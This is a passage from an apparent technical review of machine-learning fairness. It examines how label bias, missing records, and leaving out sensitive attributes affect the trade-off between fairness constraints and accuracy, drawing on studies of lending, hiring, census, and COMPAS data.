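Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because it relies on recorded negatives. In the loan example, half of group B's repayers are mislabelled as defaulters. A lender that makes no real mistakes has a false positive rate of zero in group A. In group B, 70 of every 100 applicants are recorded as defaulters, and the lender correctly approves 30 of them, so its measured false positive rate is 43%. Equalized odds requires the two rates to be equal, so it rules out the perfect classifier.

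Reweighting gives group B's recorded positives extra weight until their share of the group matches the share in group A. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, the true base rate is 25% in both groups. If two thirds of B's negatives are missing from the data and half of its positives are mislabeled as negative, B's recorded base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. The algorithm then scores the best classifier and one that rejects everyone in group B equally.

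Demographic parity can overcompensate when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group would repay, prediction is perfect, and half of group B's repayers never entered the records. Only a third of B's remaining records then belong to repayers. To approve half of those records, matching group A's rate, the lender has to approve a quarter of B's defaulters as well as all its repayers. In the real population, it then approves 62.5% of group B, though only 50% would repay. Mislabelling leaves everyone in the data, so the best classifier still satisfies parity, as the loan example shows. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations under mislabelling, but their counterexample concerns missing records.

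All of this assumes equal true base rates, bias that affects members of group B at random, and unlimited data. Blum and Stangl defend the first assumption by pointing to offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Sharma and Deshpande relax another assumption by letting the classifier's error rate vary from person to person. They also cover models that give no decision in uncertain cases.

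### Experiments with simulated bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested demographic parity under both kinds of bias. They simulated some data sets in which the true outcome did not depend on group membership. For others, they used the COMPAS records, treated recorded reoffending within two years as the true outcome, and added label bias.

Wick and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones. The first penalised the squared gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities in the training data. The second, their own method, applied the same penalty to a separate pool of people without recorded outcomes. The third reweighted the training records. They measured fairness as the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's, so that 1 means parity. For accuracy they used the F1 score, which combines precision with the true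 positive rate, averaged over positive and negative predictions. They ran each test on ten simulated data sets or ten random splits of COMPAS.

Measured against the biased labels, the fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one, which is the usual trade-off. Measured against the true labels, they were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. This result relied on base rates that the design made equal across groups. In COMPAS the groups' rates differ, and Wick and colleagues had to drop some test cases to make them equal. When they kept the difference, the fair classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary one unless label bias was large. That agrees with the earlier calculation for perfect prediction and groups of equal size, in which enforcing parity was more accurate than reproducing the biased records only if more than half of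 the gap was bias.

A second experiment held label bias at 20% and made positive cases from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data, but not in the test data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Wick and colleagues write that the two methods that enforced parity on the training data "overcompensate"; these methods selected the protected group at a higher rate than the other group. Both errors reduced accuracy, even when measured against the biased labels. As in the example with missing repayers, equal rates in a skewed sample are unequal rates in the population.

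Their own method kept the ratio close to 1 however skewed the training data became, and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. This worked because its extra pool came from the same population as the test cases. To copy this, a developer needs a representative sample of people and their group membership, but not their outcomes. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) builds on these experiments with a causal model that generates fair labels, and proposes altering the training data to approximate those labels.

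### Pupils with two sets of labels

Simulated bias is only as realistic as the researcher's assumptions. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) instead used a real data set of 856 pupils with two sets of labels. One set comes from people who read some of a pupil's details and guessed whether the pupil would succeed at school, and the other records what actually happened. They trained models on the guesses and tested them against both sets, with sex and parents' education as the sensitive attributes. Their benchmark covers ten methods, including constraints, representation removal and post-processing, and averages results over five random splits.

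Models became less accurate as they became fairer when scored against the guesses, but more accurate when scored against the real outcomes. Methods that had the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the real outcomes, so a developer with only the guesses would have picked the wrong method. This is the best evidence outside simulations that biased labels can make a fairness constraint appear to reduce accuracy when it actually increases it. But it comes from one small data set, and Defrance and colleagues note that some bias probably remains in the real outcomes.

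They also ran the methods on much larger US census data with a single set of labels. One task was to predict public health insurance for 1.1 million people. Without any correction, AUROC was 81.2%, and the selection rate of the group furthest from the average differed from it by 48% in relative terms. Combinations such as older Black women counted as separate groups. When the permitted difference was cut to 20%, one penalty method still reached 81.2%. The representation method of Zemel and colleagues, which removes sensitive information, fell to 63.0%. A constraint that produces yes-or-no decisions fell to 66.3%, but AUROC puts it at a disadvantage because the measure favors finely graded scores. At least on this task, AUROC depended more on the choice of method than on the fairness requirement, and removing sensitive information lowered AUROC the most.

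### The claim that the trade-off is a myth

Some legal scholars go further and reject the general idea of a trade-off. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft for the WeRobot conference, argues that accuracy is always measured against an output variable that someone chose. An employer wants good employees but trains its model on past hires, and a court wants to know who will reoffend but has data on rearrests. A constraint that makes a model worse at predicting the recorded variable may make it better at predicting the outcome the employer or court cares about. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply this argument to COMPAS and conclude that constraints do not necessarily reduce accuracy about reoffending, because rearrest data magnify racial disparities.

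This part of the argument fits the simulations, and the proofs do not contradict it, since they measure loss against the recorded outcome.

Cofone's supporting arguments are weaker. One is that metrics such as equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy because they already incorporate it. But equalized odds requires error rates to be equal, not low. In the original loan pool, imposing exact equalized odds lowered accuracy from 78% to 70%. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues point out in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity* that equal opportunity is compatible with maximal accuracy when the features fully determine the outcome, but that the matter is more complicated when they don't. In lending, hiring and medicine, the features nearly always leave the outcome uncertain.

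Another argument relies on model multiplicity, the finding that many different models often reach almost the same accuracy on a task. A developer may therefore find a fairer model with little or no loss of accuracy. This is useful advice for anyone who chose their first model arbitrarily, but when the true base rates differ between groups, every model that satisfies demographic parity is still subject to the minimum error.

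Cofone accepts that a trade-off is possible when the fairness metric does not incorporate accuracy and the output variable is unbiased and closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about. These conditions are close to what the proofs imply, apart from the mistake about error-rate metrics. The word "myth" fairly describes the belief that every constraint reduces real accuracy, but not the trade-off itself.

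*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) notes that when records misestimate people, correcting the error should in principle make decisions both fairer and more useful, but in practice a trade-off often persists because developers have only the same flawed data. They may know that the labels are biased but not by how much. Cofone cites some criminologists who estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, and others who put the gap between 9% and 22%. A constraint that suits the higher estimate would overcompensate badly if the lower one is right, and Cofone acknowledges that a correction can overshoot.

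*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) offers a different way to reconcile the two sides. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, it defines a total unfairness, spread across several metrics, that shrinks as accuracy rises. An adjustment that keeps accuracy the same only moves unfairness from one metric to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Accuracy can therefore conflict with any single metric without conflicting with overall fairness.

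### A lending simulation that favoured unawareness

Constraints often did better in the studies so far than their reputation suggests, but Bansal (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, found the opposite. He simulated loan applicants with a gender, one of two races, and features such as income, education and credit score. For each applicant, he generated the true repayment outcome and a biased record of it. The baseline was a logistic regression trained on the biased records with gender and race as inputs, and the unaware model left both out. For the constrained versions, Bansal adjusted the approval thresholds after training, a form of post-processing. He also trained an unconstrained model on the true labels.

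Loans earned 10% interest, and the lender lost 70% of the amount on a default. Bansal reports profit and return on the money lent, from which the amount lent and the share repaid follow:

| Model | Net loss | Amount lent | Share repaid | Gap in approval rates, gender | Gap in approval rates, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | $154,000 | $1.8m | 77% | 1.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Baseline | $180,000 | $2.0m | 76% | 7.4 points | 8.2 points |
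| Equal opportunity, race | $365,000 | $2.5m | 69% | 9.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Demographic parity, gender | $398,000 | $3.0m | 71% | 0.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Equal opportunity, gender | $404,000 | $3.0m | 71% | 0.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Trained on true labels | $432,000 | $3.0m | 70% | 1.3 points | 8.5 points |
| Demographic parity, race | $450,000 | $2.7m | 67% | 10.6 points | 0.4 points |

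All seven models lost money. If a share $R$ of the money lent comes back, the return is $0.1R-0.7(1-R)$, which is zero at $R=87.5\%$. Every model was well below that share, so lending more tended to lose more, whatever the reason for the extra loans. A lender that refused everyone would have done better than all of the models and satisfied demographic parity exactly. The model trained on true labels had no constraint, but it lost $432,000 because it lent the most.

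The decision threshold explains much of this. With well-calibrated scores, the lender should approve only applicants with at least an 87.5% chance of repaying, but the usual threshold of 50% admits many whose chance is far lower. Bansal found the best balance of profit and fairness at thresholds around 98%. He does not specify whether the losses count true or biased repayments. If they count the biased ones, they include defaults that never happened, which makes loans to the disadvantaged groups look less profitable than they were.

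The unprofitable loan terms only partly explain the results, since the constrained models also had lower repayment rates. At 20% interest and a 50% loss on default, the break-even repayment rate drops to 71.4%. Bansal reports that unawareness then earns $70,000. Under the same terms, the other loans in the table would produce a profit of about $63,000 for the baseline and a loss of about $14,000 for gender parity. Unawareness still comes out ahead, but its advantage over gender parity shrinks from $244,000 to about $84,000.

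The models also differed in fairness. The unaware model nearly closed the gender gap, but it approved the disadvantaged race at only about a quarter of the other race's rate, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold. Only the model constrained to demographic parity for race met that threshold for race. Each constraint covered a single attribute and widened the gap on the other. Bansal did not test a constraint on both attributes or one enforced during training, so the simulation provides little evidence about either kind.

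Bansal suggests that unawareness succeeded because gender and race may be only weakly related to the other features in his synthetic data. If so, deleting the two columns removes most of the model's information about group membership, along with whatever penalty it had learned from the biased records. He warns that real lending data may contain stronger proxies, from which a model could relearn the same penalty.

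## Experiments that leave the sensitive attribute out

Bansal's warning about proxies is one of two standard objections to leaving out the sensitive attribute. The other is that the model then has less information and may predict worse, possibly for every group.

### The two objections

Wang and colleagues consider leaving out the sensitive attribute (unawareness) generally insufficient for fairness because proxies such as location remain in the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that nearly every feature in common use correlates with some protected attribute. They also cite literacy tests, which did not mention race but kept Black Americans from voting until the 1960s. A stricter policy, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression, also drops the features most correlated with the attribute.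 But some of those features, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the second objection with COMPAS scores from Broward County. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five, because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A judge who relied on the score would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a developer can safely drop an attribute only if it adds no predictive power. In the same county's records, adding race had not improved the AUROC of the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues built.

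A model that leaves out race and gender can misjudge the risk of particular groups even if its overall accuracy barely changes. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online lender made in 2019. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained their own models on the same features. AUROC was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with both, estimated from borrowers' names, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet the model without race and gender overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers, and adding them corrected both errors. The lender's returns fit this pattern. It earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, and 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers compared with at least 8.3% for the other racial groups.

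Coots and colleagues estimate that switching to the aware model, which uses the sensitive attributes, would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower Black applicants' by 3. Leaving out the attributes therefore hurt women and helped Black applicants. In general, it hurts a group whose members do better than their other features suggest and helps one whose members do worse. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) summarises work by Kelley and Ovchinnikov, who found that excluding gender from credit models made gender discrimination worse, as one would expect if women repay more reliably than men with similar records.

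Each of the two objections is also weaker where the other is stronger, because both depend on how strong the proxies for the sensitive attribute are. Strong proxies preserve both accuracy and the gap between groups. With weak proxies, accuracy may fall, but the part of the gap that came from the attribute itself disappears.

Adding the sensitive attribute can also make predictions worse for some groups, even when it reduces the overall error rate. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained logistic regressions to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea. Adding sex and age group reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30 it fell from 38% to 27%, but for men under 30 it rose from 24% to 27%, and for women over 60 from 19% to 22%. The model had one adjustment for sex and one for age, and added them together. If being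 young and being female each raise the risk on average, such a model predicts the highest risk for young women, even if the combination actually lowers it.

### How one group coefficient widens a gap

Logistic regression, probably the most common model for data of this kind, treats group membership as follows:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c_0+c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n+c_G\,g$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, the $x$'s are the other features, and $g$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The left-hand side is the log-odds. The coefficient $c_G$ shifts the log-odds of everyone in group B by the same amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on the person's probability before the shift.

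Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, give an example in which a model assigns a 95% chance to a person in group A and a 90% chance to a person in group B with identical features. Their log-odds are 2.94 and 2.20, so $c_G$ is about −0.75. A person in group B with a 50% chance has log-odds of zero, and the same features in group A give log-odds of 0.75, or a 68% chance. The gap between the groups is therefore 5 percentage points near the top of the range and 18 in the middle. If the decision threshold is 50%, anyone in group A who scores between 50% and 68% gets a positive decision that a person in group B with the same features would not.

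A model can therefore have accurate scores and still produce a larger gap in decisions than in outcomes. In an extreme case, everyone in group A scores 55% and everyone in group B scores 45%. If the scores are right, the base rates differ by 10 points, but with a cutoff of 50%, the selection rates differ by 100 points.

Höltgen and Oliver demonstrated the effect on census data from New York, using only education and sex to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000.

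| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Aware boosted trees | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Unaware logistic regression | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

The logistic regression that used sex as an input selected men with an associate's degree but required a master's degree from women. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can fit a different pattern for each sex, set a higher bar for men than logistic regression did and were slightly more accurate. About a third of the 26-point gap therefore came from the rigid form of logistic regression, which overestimated men's incomes around the threshold.

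Removing sex as an input reversed the gap, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy barely changed. However, the model now slightly overestimated women's chances near the threshold. Developers who care about demographic parity would consider this result an improvement, but those who care about calibration by group would not.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

The New York result is a case of model multiplicity, which Cofone used to argue that fairness need not reduce accuracy. The differences between equally accurate models can be large. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives an example of four equally accurate linear classifiers, any two of which disagree on 50 of 100 cases. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models make the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone, but one estimates a person's risk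 at 9.3% and the other at 40%.

Höltgen and Oliver calculate how far a model can depart from the most accurate one for a given loss of accuracy. As with a tightening constraint, the decisions that reduce accuracy least when reversed are those closest to the threshold. Each reversal loses $|2p-1|$ correct decisions on average, where $p$ is the person's true chance of the outcome. Suppose 10% of people have a chance of 49% or 51%, another 10% have 45% or 55%, and everyone else is further from 50%. Reversing every decision in the closest tenth lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, and reversing half of the next tenth lowers it by another 0.5. A developer willing to lose 0.7 points can therefore use a model that disagrees with the most accurate one about 15% of people. If the groups are equally large and all the reversals favour one group over the other, the gap in selection rates changes by 30 points.

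An unaware model's reversals cannot be targeted so precisely, but if the group coefficient is large, many of them will still narrow the gap between groups. In the national census data on income, the coefficient for women was −0.86. Setting it to zero while keeping the rest of the model reverses the decision for every woman with a score between 30% and 50%. These women made up 6.9% of the whole population, and selecting them narrows the gap between men and women by about 14 points. Höltgen and Oliver put the effect on accuracy at no more than 0.7 points, but their formula does not give that figure. If the original scores are well calibrated, the loss could be as high as 2.8 points, but only if all of these women scored close to 30%.

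### Results on census and employment data

In their main experiments, Höltgen and Oliver retrained each model without the sensitive attribute. They used US census data to predict income for up to 1.7 million people and employment for up to 3.2 million. They also predicted whether each of 69,372 Swiss jobseekers would work for at least six months of the next two years. They removed sex or race from the census data, and gender or citizenship from the Swiss data, and compared logistic regression with boosted trees.

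Leaving out the sensitive attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1% and sometimes raised it. It also reduced the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%. The census samples are so large that chance is unlikely to explain the small differences in accuracy. On the income task, switching from logistic regression to boosted trees raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, so the type of model affected accuracy far more than whether the model used sex as an input.

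Removing sex from the logistic regression for income cut the gap by about 80%, but removing race from the census models generally cut it by only about 20%. The base rates for income differed by similar amounts, 15 points between men and women and 14 between white and Black people. The most likely explanation is that the other features, which include occupation, education and place of birth, account for more of the racial gap than of the gap between men and women. If so, the proxy objection is largely right about race in these data, and accuracy held up partly because the proxies still contained most of the information.

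Logistic regression did not always produce the largest gap. On the employment task, it selected women more often than men, although men were 6 percentage points more likely to have a job. The boosted trees showed the 80% reduction on that task.

These results compare unaware models with aware ones, and Höltgen and Oliver deliberately left out both fairness constraints and adjusted thresholds. Their experiments therefore cannot show that unawareness is the best option among models of similar accuracy. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), which covers many models trained on lending and income data, notes that searching for low disparity can find models that are both fairer and more accurate.

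### Austria's model for jobseekers

Austria's public employment service developed a model that sorts jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. It planned to offer expensive job training only to people at medium risk. A published logistic regression that approximates the model has a coefficient of −0.14 for women and a further penalty for care obligations that applies only to women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group. Defenders of the system said it reflected people's real chances on the labour market. After legal and political disputes, the system was still not in use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

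The researchers could not get the Austrian data, so they rebuilt the system with the Swiss records. It classified jobseekers as high-risk if their estimated chance of working at least six of the next 24 months was below 25%. The results are averages over ten random splits, so the gaps do not exactly match the rounded rates.

| Model | Men at high risk | Women at high risk | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
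| Aware logistic regression | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 0.680 |
| Unaware logistic regression | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 0.680 |
| Aware boosted trees | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 0.700 |
| Unaware boosted trees | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, leaving out gender removed almost two thirds of the gap and lowered AUROC by 0.003, about as much as it varied between splits. Slightly more men and considerably fewer women lost access to training. The trees produced a much larger gap than logistic regression here, so the rigid group coefficient cannot be the only way a model that uses gender disadvantages women.

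This is good evidence against the claim that the Austrian model needed gender to be accurate, though the Swiss population and features differ from the Austrian ones. AUROC is also an imprecise measure for this purpose because it covers the ranking of all jobseekers, while the policy depends on the few near the 25% line. Höltgen and Oliver also question the premise that people at medium risk gain most from training, which neither model tests.

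### An unaware network that lost ten points

The strongest result on the other side comes from *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022), which requires that a decision not change when only a person's sensitive attributes change. Any unaware model meets this requirement automatically, but FETA starts from an aware neural network. It searches for people whose decision would change if their sensitive attributes were different, adds these altered cases to the training data with the original outcome, and retrains. To decide a new case, it runs the network with every possible combination of sensitive attributes and takes the most common decision.

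| Data set | Unconstrained network | FETA | Unaware network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 1,000 people | 76.7% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Adult, rebuilt version, 49,000 people | 81.6% | 79.5% | 78.9% |
| Law School, 86,000 people | 82.7% | 84.1% | 74.2% |

On Law School, the unaware network was ten points less accurate than FETA, but the missing attributes cannot account for this gap. FETA's vote is the same for everyone with the same remaining features, so its final decisions do not depend on the person's own sensitive attributes either. FETA is therefore also an unaware decision rule, although its developers used an aware model to build it, and the best possible unaware model would be at least as accurate.

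The amount of training explains the difference better. Mohammadi and colleagues first trained the aware network for 100 passes through the Law School data, then retrained it for 50 rounds on 2% of the data at a time. The unaware network got only as much training as the second stage. If it drew a new sample each round, as FETA did, that comes to about one full pass. On Adult, it comes to half a pass, while the aware network had up to 500 passes before retraining. An unaware network that scores 74.2% on Law School has learned very little, since predicting the most common outcome for everybody scores 73.0%.

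Mohammadi and colleagues also reran a competing method that enforces this kind of fairness. It reached 74.1% accuracy on Law School, while its developers had reported 84.4%. The data splits and settings differed, so a method can evidently lose ten points on this data set for reasons other than fairness. The constrained network even beat the unconstrained one, which suggests that the unconstrained network had not finished learning.

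The result for German credit is harder to dismiss, because the unaware network trained on all the data for 50 rounds. However, it still trained far less than the aware one, and with only 1,000 people in the dataset, accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points between test samples. On Adult, the unaware network was only 2.7 points less accurate than the unconstrained one, although it lacked age, marital status, race, native country and sex. Höltgen and Oliver removed one attribute at a time. Age and marital status help predict income, so removing all five attributes should reduce accuracy more than removing sex alone.

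### A hiring audit in which the disparity remained

Barach (2026) tested the proxy objection in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, using the original Adult data and treating a high income as a stand-in for an employer's decision to advance a candidate. He trained a logistic regression on education, working hours, type of employer, sex, race and whether a person was over 40. He then set sex, race and the over-40 indicator to the same values for everyone, scored everyone again, and corrected each decision that changed.

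The correction raised women's selection rate from 0.078 to 0.449 times men's, still far below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. For race, the ratio rose from 0.386 to 0.582. In a second test on COMPAS, it rose from 0.645 to 0.703. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to features such as education and hours worked, which count as merit but correlate with sex and race.

Much of the apparent conflict between Barach's results and those of Höltgen and Oliver disappears when both are measured with the same metric. Barach's figures imply that the selection rate on Adult fell from about 18% to 8% for men and rose from about 1% to 4% for women. The gap shrank from 17 points to between 4 and 5, a reduction of about three quarters. On COMPAS, the gap shrank by about a sixth. Both reductions are within the range that Höltgen and Oliver found. A reduction of this size can still leave a ratio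 of selection rates that fails the four-fifths rule, especially when the model selects few people.

Most of the improvement on Adult came from accepting fewer men. The correction changed 8% of decisions, but fewer than 1% were rejections that became acceptances. When a model selects half as many people, the gap in percentage points tends to shrink even if fairness doesn't improve, so the ratio is the better measure here.

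Barach also kept the weights that the model had learned with the sensitive attributes present. If he had retrained it without those attributes, as Höltgen and Oliver did, the model could have put more weight on the proxies and restored some of the disparity. His test therefore probably makes unawareness look more effective than it would be in practice. The test measures selection rates, not accuracy, so it supports the first objection but provides no evidence about the second.

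### When leaving the attribute out is cheap

The cost can be worked out for people who have the same remaining features. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the shares of them in each group, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their true chances of a positive outcome. With a threshold of one half, a perfect aware model is more accurate only if one chance is above the threshold and the other below. An unaware model must then make the same decision for both groups, and its accuracy among these people is lower by

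$$\min\big(s_A\,|2p_A-1|,\;s_B\,|2p_B-1|\big)$$

Suppose the groups are equally common among them. If the chances are 52% and 48%, leaving out the attribute lowers accuracy by 2 points and removes a 100-point gap in selection rates. If they are 70% and 30%, it lowers accuracy by 20 points. If they are 90% and 70%, no decision changes, but the unaware model gives everyone a score of 80%, which is 10 points too low for one group and 10 points too high for the other. This error would not affect a lender that only approves or refuses, but a lender that sets interest rates by risk, like the one in the audit by Coots and colleagues, would charge both groups the wrong rate.

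Unawareness should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when the group effect is weak once the other features are known, or when the people whose decisions it changes are close to the threshold. The loss is also small when there are strong proxies, because nearly everyone with a given set of features then belongs to the same group. But strong proxies also leave most of the gap in place, as they did for race in the census data.

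Leaving out the sensitive attribute greatly reduces accuracy when the same feature means different things in different groups. Suppose a positive test result gives members of group A an 80% chance of a good outcome and members of group B a 20% chance, and a negative result reverses these figures. If equal numbers from each group get each result and no other feature reveals group membership, a model without the attribute can be right only 50% of the time, while a model with it can be right 80% of the time. Adding the attribute to a logistic regression as a single coefficient would not help, because that shifts group B's scores without changing how the model uses the test result. The developer would need a more flexible model or a separate one for each group. Wang, Hsu and Diaz (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, prove that under certain conditions a model without the attribute must perform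 worse than separate models, but that separate models are not necessarily better when data are limited.

Höltgen and Oliver do not recommend dropping sensitive attributes by default, and say that some clinical models may need them. They advise developers to train models both with and without the attributes where they can. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise compare the two versions for each group. This requires only one extra model, but it also requires group data, which US lenders usually lack.

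## How constrained models infer the group from other features

Some developers want a model that never receives the sensitive attribute but whose decisions still satisfy a fairness metric. They can use the attribute to enforce a constraint during training, then withhold it when the model decides new cases. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call this a disparate learning process. They argue that the resulting model still relies on group membership through proxies, which is less accurate than using the attribute openly.

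### Why the constraint rewards proxies

Suppose a lender has to raise group B's approval rate relative to group A's. A model that doesn't use group membership as an input cannot raise group B's scores directly, so it can narrow the gap only by changing how it treats features that are more common in one group than in the other. The constraint therefore makes a feature that predicts group membership but not repayment useful for narrowing the gap, even though ordinary training would give that feature almost no weight.

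In the earlier example of Menon and Williamson's best blind rule, the threshold is 56% for an applicant who probably belongs to group A and 44% for one who probably belongs to group B. The lender therefore refuses a loan to a member of group B who has a 55% chance of repaying but resembles group A. It approves a loan to another member of group B who has a 45% chance and resembles group B. A member of group A who resembles group B also gets the 44% threshold.

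Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that a blind method that predicts a number, such as a salary, under exact demographic parity cannot avoid such reversals unless the original predictor already satisfied parity. The proof assumes that any set of features could belong to a member of either group. Suppose a blind predictor satisfied parity and kept the original order within each group. Someone at the 70th percentile of their group before the correction would still be there afterwards. Parity gives both groups the same distribution of new predictions, so each new prediction marks the same percentile in both groups. A given set of features has one original prediction and one new one, whichever group the person belongs to, so the original prediction must also have marked the same percentile in both groups.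 The original predictor therefore already satisfied parity.

The problem disappears when the features identify the group perfectly, because a blind model can then reproduce separate group thresholds exactly. It also disappears when the features carry no information about the group, since a blind model then has no gap to close. Most real data lie between these extremes.

### Hiring by hair length

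Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. The employer had hired on experience alone, with a cutoff of about ten years.

An ordinary classifier matched 96% of the employer's decisions on test cases and hired women at 26% of men's rate. Lipton and colleagues then applied the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. The new model hired women at 105% of men's rate by favoring long hair, but its accuracy fell to 74%. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, while several long-haired men with too little experience gained offers.

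Most of the lost accuracy is due to parity. The simulation's formulas imply base rates of about 55% for men and 15% for women, so any rule with equal hiring rates must be wrong about at least 20% of applicants. Separate experience thresholds for men and women would come close to that minimum. Roughly 16 of the 22 points lost are therefore due to parity, and the other 6 or so come from the model's blindness to gender and the crude proxy for the parity gap.

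Separate group thresholds are the most accurate way to reach parity, so a blind rule that selects the same share of each group can at best match their accuracy, as Lipton and colleagues also proved. An employer that openly uses separate thresholds can ensure that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision, which a blind rule cannot guarantee. Constraining a blind model gives developers a reason to collect features that predict only group membership.

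### Results on real data

The next test used about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. Faculty had accepted men and women at almost the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the accepted women as rejected. Gender was hard to predict from the other features (AUROC 0.59). An unconstrained model admitted women at 71.4% of men's rate, and the constraint raised this to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% if accuracy could fall by up to one more percentage point. Although the constraint was meant to help women, five of the 43 applicants it moved from admission to rejection were women.

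Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The percentages below are the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Unconstrained | Blind constraint | Group thresholds at the constrained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 31% (85%) | 29% (85%) | 53% |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82% (89%) | 102% (89%) | 100% |
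| Credit default, sex | 88% (82%) | 85% (74%) | 100% |
| Employee departures, marital status | 65% (87%) | 69% (86%) | 100% |
| Customer departures, marital status | 49% (80%) | 84% (79%) | 100% |

Group thresholds came closer to parity on all five tasks, though only slightly on the bank marketing data. But the table compares them with only one constraint method, whose covariance measure tracks the parity gap poorly. On the income and credit data, that method made the ratio slightly worse, which the best blind rule would not do. The table therefore probably overstates how much worse blind rules do than group thresholds.

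A more recent test found a much smaller loss of accuracy. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) turns Divol and Gaucher's result into a method for adjusting a trained model's predictions without using the sensitive attribute. The researchers predicted the first-year grades of 20,649 law students and the violent crime rates of 1,994 US communities, with race as the sensitive attribute. Over ten random splits, one version of this blind method came close to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness achieved by a method that used race openly. A simpler approach, which guesses each case's group and then applies that group's correction, did worse. A blind method has to estimate group membership, but treating uncertain guesses as facts makes it less accurate and less fair.

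### What neural networks learn under a parity penalty

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), tested whether neural networks trained with a fairness constraint infer the group. They trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, and penalised the gap between two groups' average scores. For each of 72 combinations of task and sensitive attribute, they tried twelve penalty weights. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the last internal layer.

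In 71 of the 72 combinations, the sensitive attribute became easier to predict from the model's representation as the fairness penalty grew, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, a penalty intended to make decisions independent of sex raised the classifier's accuracy at recognising sex by more than 8 points, to 98%.

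To test whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built one that does so explicitly. It has two outputs, or heads. One gives a score $f(x)$ for the task, and the other gives an estimate $g(x)$ of group membership, close to 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The decision is positive when

$$f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2>0$$

If $g$ is always right, the first group's threshold for $f$ is $-a_2$ and the second group's is $-(a_1+a_2)$. Both heads are linear functions of the same last layer, so the developer can merge them into one. The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one and takes only the photograph as input.

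This network nearly matched the accuracy of open group thresholds, which need the recorded attribute. The two methods were within one percentage point of each other on all eight tasks, whether the gap had to shrink by 50% or 80%. The penalty method was much harder to control. It reached the 50% target on five tasks and the 80% target on only one.

Lohaus and colleagues then chose $a_1$ and $a_2$ to imitate the penalised networks. On the attractiveness task, the imitation agreed with a penalised network about as often as a retrained copy of that network did. When they replaced each person's $g(x)$ with the typical value for the other group, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained the network. On the smiling task, where the penalty had only narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10, the same replacement changed few decisions.

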